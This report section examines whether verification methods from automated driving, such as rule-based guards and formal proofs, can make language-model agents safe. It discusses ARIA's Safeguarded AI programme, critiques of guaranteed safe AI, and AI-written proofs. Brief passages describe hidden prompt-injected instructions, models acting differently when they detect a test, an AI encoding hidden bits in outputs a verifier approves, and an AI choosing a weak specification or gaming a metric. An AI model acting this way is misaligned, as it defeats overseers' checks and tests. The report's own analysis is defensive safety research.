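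Formal methods have gone further in other parts of the car. *Practical Applications of Formal Methods to Automotive Systems* describes joint research with more than ten companies, including a collaboration lasting over ten years in which the researchers verified two commercial operating systems for cars. Those systems follow a detailed written standard, and program code defines their behaviour. The developers of a driving rule, however, must first agree on what other road users may do.

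## What carries over to open-ended AI

An authority can approve an automated car for certain roads and weather because driving is the car's only task. Open-ended AI systems accept any task a user can describe, and act through text, code and other software. The main examples are language-model agents, in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an email, reads the result and chooses the next action.

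Suppose a company gives an agent access to its files and email. One employee asks it to free up disk space, and another asks it to send the year's sales figures to an outside auditor. The agent might delete contracts the company still needs, or send the auditor the payroll as well.

### What the driving proofs relied on

The driving proofs relied on five conditions. The file agent meets some of them better than a car does and others hardly at all.

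| Condition | Car | File agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable state | Positions and speeds, with errors | Exact records of files, permissions and commands, but none of whether a paragraph is misleading |
| Known physics | Equations for motion and braking | Exact rules for what a command does to a disk, but none for what a reader does with an email |
| Short list of harms | Mainly collisions | Lost and leaked files are easy to list, but bad advice takes endless forms |
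| Fallback | Brake to a standstill | Refuse the command, although nobody can recall a sent email |
| Agreed duties of others | The five RSS principles | Company policy for colleagues, nothing for attackers |

Attackers make the last condition much harder to meet. Hasuo leaves freak events out of the driving proofs because nobody would hold the subject vehicle responsible for a crash they caused. But an attacker will look for the situations that a rule leaves out, and can hide instructions in a document that the agent will read. Proving that the attacker was to blame also does little to help a company whose payroll has leaked.

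### Rules and guards for files

An RSS rule pairs a condition with a response, and a rule for deleting files can do the same. The condition might be that every file the agent tries to delete has a working backup, and the response is to refuse the command if any file lacks one. If a guard checks every deletion, the agent cannot destroy the only copy of a file. The guard can be built without knowing how the language model works, just as a car's run-time guard can be built without knowing how the planner works.

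The rule and the guard therefore apply to deletions unchanged. They are simpler than in a car, because the computer has an exact record of which files exist and the guard can block a command immediately, while a car needs distance to brake. The proof assumes that the agent has no other way to destroy a file, such as overwriting it with an empty one, so the guard must control every program the agent can run.

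Leaks are harder to prevent. If a rule only forbids attaching the payroll to an outgoing email, the agent can still type the salaries into the message, or mention that the finance director earns twice as much as her deputy. No program can reliably recognise every such hint. A stricter rule avoids the problem by forbidding the agent to send anything outside the company once it has opened a confidential file, until someone restarts it with an empty memory. An engineer can prove that a guard enforces this rule, because the rule refers only to recorded events.

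This is the same method as assuming that the car in front will brake as hard as it can, and it has the same drawback of blocking many harmless actions. For example, if the agent opens the payroll first, it can no longer send the auditor the sales figures.

Neither rule prevents the agent from sending the auditor a misleading explanation of the figures. A guard would need a condition that it can check before the agent sends the email, and nobody knows how to write one, so the method does not transfer to this harm.

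### The other techniques

**Formulas** transfer whole for events that a computer records. With G for "always" and ¬ for "not", the stricter rule about leaks becomes

G (opened confidential file → G ¬ sent outside),

if each restart begins a new log. The usual mistakes transfer too. If employees forget to label files as confidential, the formula is trivially true and protects nothing.

**Proofs of whole manoeuvres** carry over in part. For a task such as moving an archive to a new server, engineers can work backwards as they did for the pull-over. The last step deletes the old files, so an identical copy of each must exist before it starts. The step before must therefore check the copies against the originals, and the first step needs enough free space to make them. This method doesn't work for a request to answer a customer's complaint, because the request has no final state that can be written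 as a formula.

**Margins for perception errors** have no direct counterpart, because nobody can put an upper limit on how far an agent misunderstood a request. The idea behind PURSS transfers in part. If "old drafts" could mean either of two sets of files, the agent may delete only the files that belong to both. But engineers have no calibrated probability that the user meant one of the readings they considered.

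**Repairing individual weights** does not currently transfer. Large language models have billions of weights, while the repair studies involved at most 1,800, and there is often no formula for checking whether an answer was right.

**Automatic search for failures** transfers in part. It only requires running the system, but robustness gives the search little guidance, because the payroll either leaves the company or it does not. The search also has to vary sentences and documents instead of a few numbers, although language models can help by proposing inputs.

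A more serious problem is that the search assumes the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. A cruise controller receives only positions and speeds, so the same numbers produce the same command in a simulator and on the road. An agent reads file names, dates and the wording of requests, and any of these can reveal that the company is fictional. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) warns that tests can hardly rule out that a system detects features unique to the test and behaves well only when they are present. Since then, researchers have found that language models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use, and that some behave differently when they recognize one.

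A violation found in a test is still a real failure, but a search that finds none is weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a cruise controller. Tests miss many failures even when the agent isn't deceptive. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The guard on deletions avoids this weakness because it checks each command when the agent issues it.

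### What the project has claimed beyond driving

Hasuo's group has suggested wider uses for its driving proofs. Eberhart and colleagues write that robotics and the drone industry had already shown interest in their earlier work on goal-aware rules, and that they plan to pursue these applications.

These machines meet most of the five conditions. Their positions and speeds can be measured, they follow known equations of motion, and collisions are an obvious harm to exclude. The fallback needs more thought. A drone that switches off its motors falls, so it would have to hover or land instead, and a proof would have to account for the battery. The suggestion by Eberhart and colleagues concerns physical machines like these, so it does not support extending the method to language-model agents.

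### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues is much broader. Its co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
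- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

This has the same form as the proof that a model of a car meets a requirement. The verifier can also check each output separately, so the AI system can remain a black box.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible verifiers from Level 0 to Level 10. By their descriptions, the falsification tools used on cars belong at Level 4, and searches guided by neuron coverage at Level 5. They want at least Level 8, which requires knowing how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. A formal proof reaches Level 9 or 10.

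"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" rates specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as RSS rules, fit Level 3. A Level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in every context.

Automated driving is one of their own examples. They propose a ranked set of driving rules for known scenarios, a smaller core of rules for all other scenarios, and monitors that trigger a backup when an assumption fails. The layered guard for the pull-over has much the same structure. Another example is translating a program from one language to another. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and be free of certain security flaws. The method suits translation far better than answering emails, because both programs have an exact meaning.

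They also give a formula for imperfect world models. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions, an error rate of one in a thousand guarantees only a 37% chance of safety, while one in a million guarantees 99.9%. Finding ε is difficult. A company can measure how often its backups fail, but it has no comparable way to measure how often a model of human readers is wrong.

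In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had gone further, calling this kind of proof the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. They expected it to become technically feasible soon.

### Objections and replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the proposal, collects the main objections to it. Many come from Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson argues that a proof applies only to a simplified model of the world. For example, engineers verified the software on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but proved nothing about the landing itself.

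The essay replies that a model can be vague and still be correct. For example, a model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that something with a melting point of 60 degrees will not melt. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation because it allows for everything that can happen, and perhaps more. The distance rule works this way, since it allows for any braking up to a limit. The reply is convincing for brakes and temperatures, where engineers can measure the limit.

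It is much less convincing for people. A commenter on the essay's Alignment Forum page asks how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. A model that included every possible human reaction would be sound, but it would include a disastrous reaction to any email, so the guard would have to block every email.

The specification raises a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague, with disputed borderline cases. They also warn that measurable substitutes can fail once a capable system optimises for them. If a company measured harm by counting complaints, for instance, an agent could improve the score by making complaints harder to submit. The essay concedes that the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. It describes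 the approach as better suited to well-understood systems, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. This is a strong argument against proving properties of the network itself, but it does not apply to a guard that treats the network as a black box. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that it matches reality. The driving proofs have the same limitation, but engineers can measure much of what those proofs assume, such as how hard cars brake.

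The disagreement is sharpest over machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted such machines to require a proof that a sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The essay proposes a narrower check of whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would block some useful gene therapies and miss sequences that are dangerous for other reasons, such as coding for a toxin. The essay acknowledges that even this check is beyond current capabilities.

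Building a machine that rejects a fixed list of known pathogens is a much easier goal. Dalrymple and colleagues include such machines among their near-term examples, along with computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in certain places. For the file agent, the corresponding guarantees would cover permissions, backups and the guard's code.

A commenter on Dickson's post points out that engineers can prove that a program behaves as intended and resists attack, but not that it is harmless to every other system. For example, a normal-looking request from the file agent might trigger an unknown bug in a supplier's server. To rule this out, the proof would have to include the supplier's software.

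A capable AI system might also hide information in an output that the verifier approves. The essay suggests proving that the output is the only correct one, so that the system can choose only whether to give it. This works for sorting invoices by number but not for writing a summary, which can be correct in many versions. A system that chooses between two equally good words in 96 places can encode 96 bits, enough for a random 16-character password drawn from 64 symbols.

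Overall, the critics are right about agents that advise and persuade people, and the proposal's supporters largely accept this. The supporters have a good case for narrow guarantees, but the value of those guarantees depends on how much useful work they can cover. The Alignment Forum commenter asks for an estimate of this.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas in this report is a British programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is spending £59 million on it, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. It began in 2024 with the aim of showing that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and the hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

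ARIA has since changed the method and the aim. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so the programme no longer needed to develop specialised ones. Nora Ammann, the current director, describes the new plan in the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to developing open-source tools for modelling and proof. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and wants to make society more resilient to AI instead.

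ARIA is prioritizing cybersecurity. It dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems, although existing projects in that area will run to completion. It is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones.

ARIA has moved from machines towards software, whereas ERATO MMSD started with software and extended its methods to machines. ARIA's move fits the five conditions, since a program's state and rules are known exactly. It also has a successful precedent in an American military research programme, cited by Ammann, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. The move is less encouraging for anyone who hoped for early guarantees about AI in the physical world.

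For physical systems, the thesis still describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, in effect a simplex architecture. It also expresses ERATO MMSD's original hope that category theory could provide a common language for very different kinds of model. ARIA expects AI agents to be the main users of its tools, which may make this abstract language more practical. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

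### When AI systems write the proofs

AI systems can now do much of the proving. In October 2026, OpenAI published its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science since 1999. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, explains the hypothesis with a puzzle. Each rule in a list names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The hypothesis was that the time needed to find a setting that satisfies every rule, or to show that none exists, must grow exponentially with the number of switches.

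Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, verified the refutation. Another OpenAI proof concerned the equations of fluid flow. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

The logical part of deriving a driving rule is far simpler than either of these proofs, so AI systems could probably save much of the person-month that Hasuo estimated for each scenario. People would still have to choose the assumptions and check the formulas.

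Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that even after the refutation's proof has been checked, people still have to check whether the formal statement expresses the intended result. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement does so correctly, with a somewhat weaker bound on the running time. He also calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses. No computer could store such a puzzle, so the algorithm makes no practical puzzle easier to solve.

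A machine-checked proof also doesn't have to be understandable. 许 reports that Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis, called the first version of OpenAI's proof completely unreadable. Outside experts prepared a clearer version before publication. Hasuo's team valued proofs partly because people can follow their steps, and an AI-written proof may not have this advantage. Specialists who certify a car or an agent might have to trust the checker to verify the reasoning and concentrate on the assumptions and the statement being proved.

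Ammann likewise expects that as AI systems produce more proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully. AI can help by finding counterexamples and hidden assumptions, much as STL Debugger helped the Japanese team find mistakes in its traffic formulas. Dalrymple thinks a proof checker is harder to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof must cover every case. But an AI system that writes both the specification and the proof can make its task easier by choosing a weak specification. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore argues against fully automating the modelling and for models that people can check.

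A specification written in good faith can still be wrong. The company might ask for a clean-up program that deletes only files nobody has opened for five years. An AI system could write the program and prove that it follows this rule, and Lean could confirm the proof. The program might then delete the warehouse's insurance policy, which the company still needs but has not had to open because there has never been a fire.
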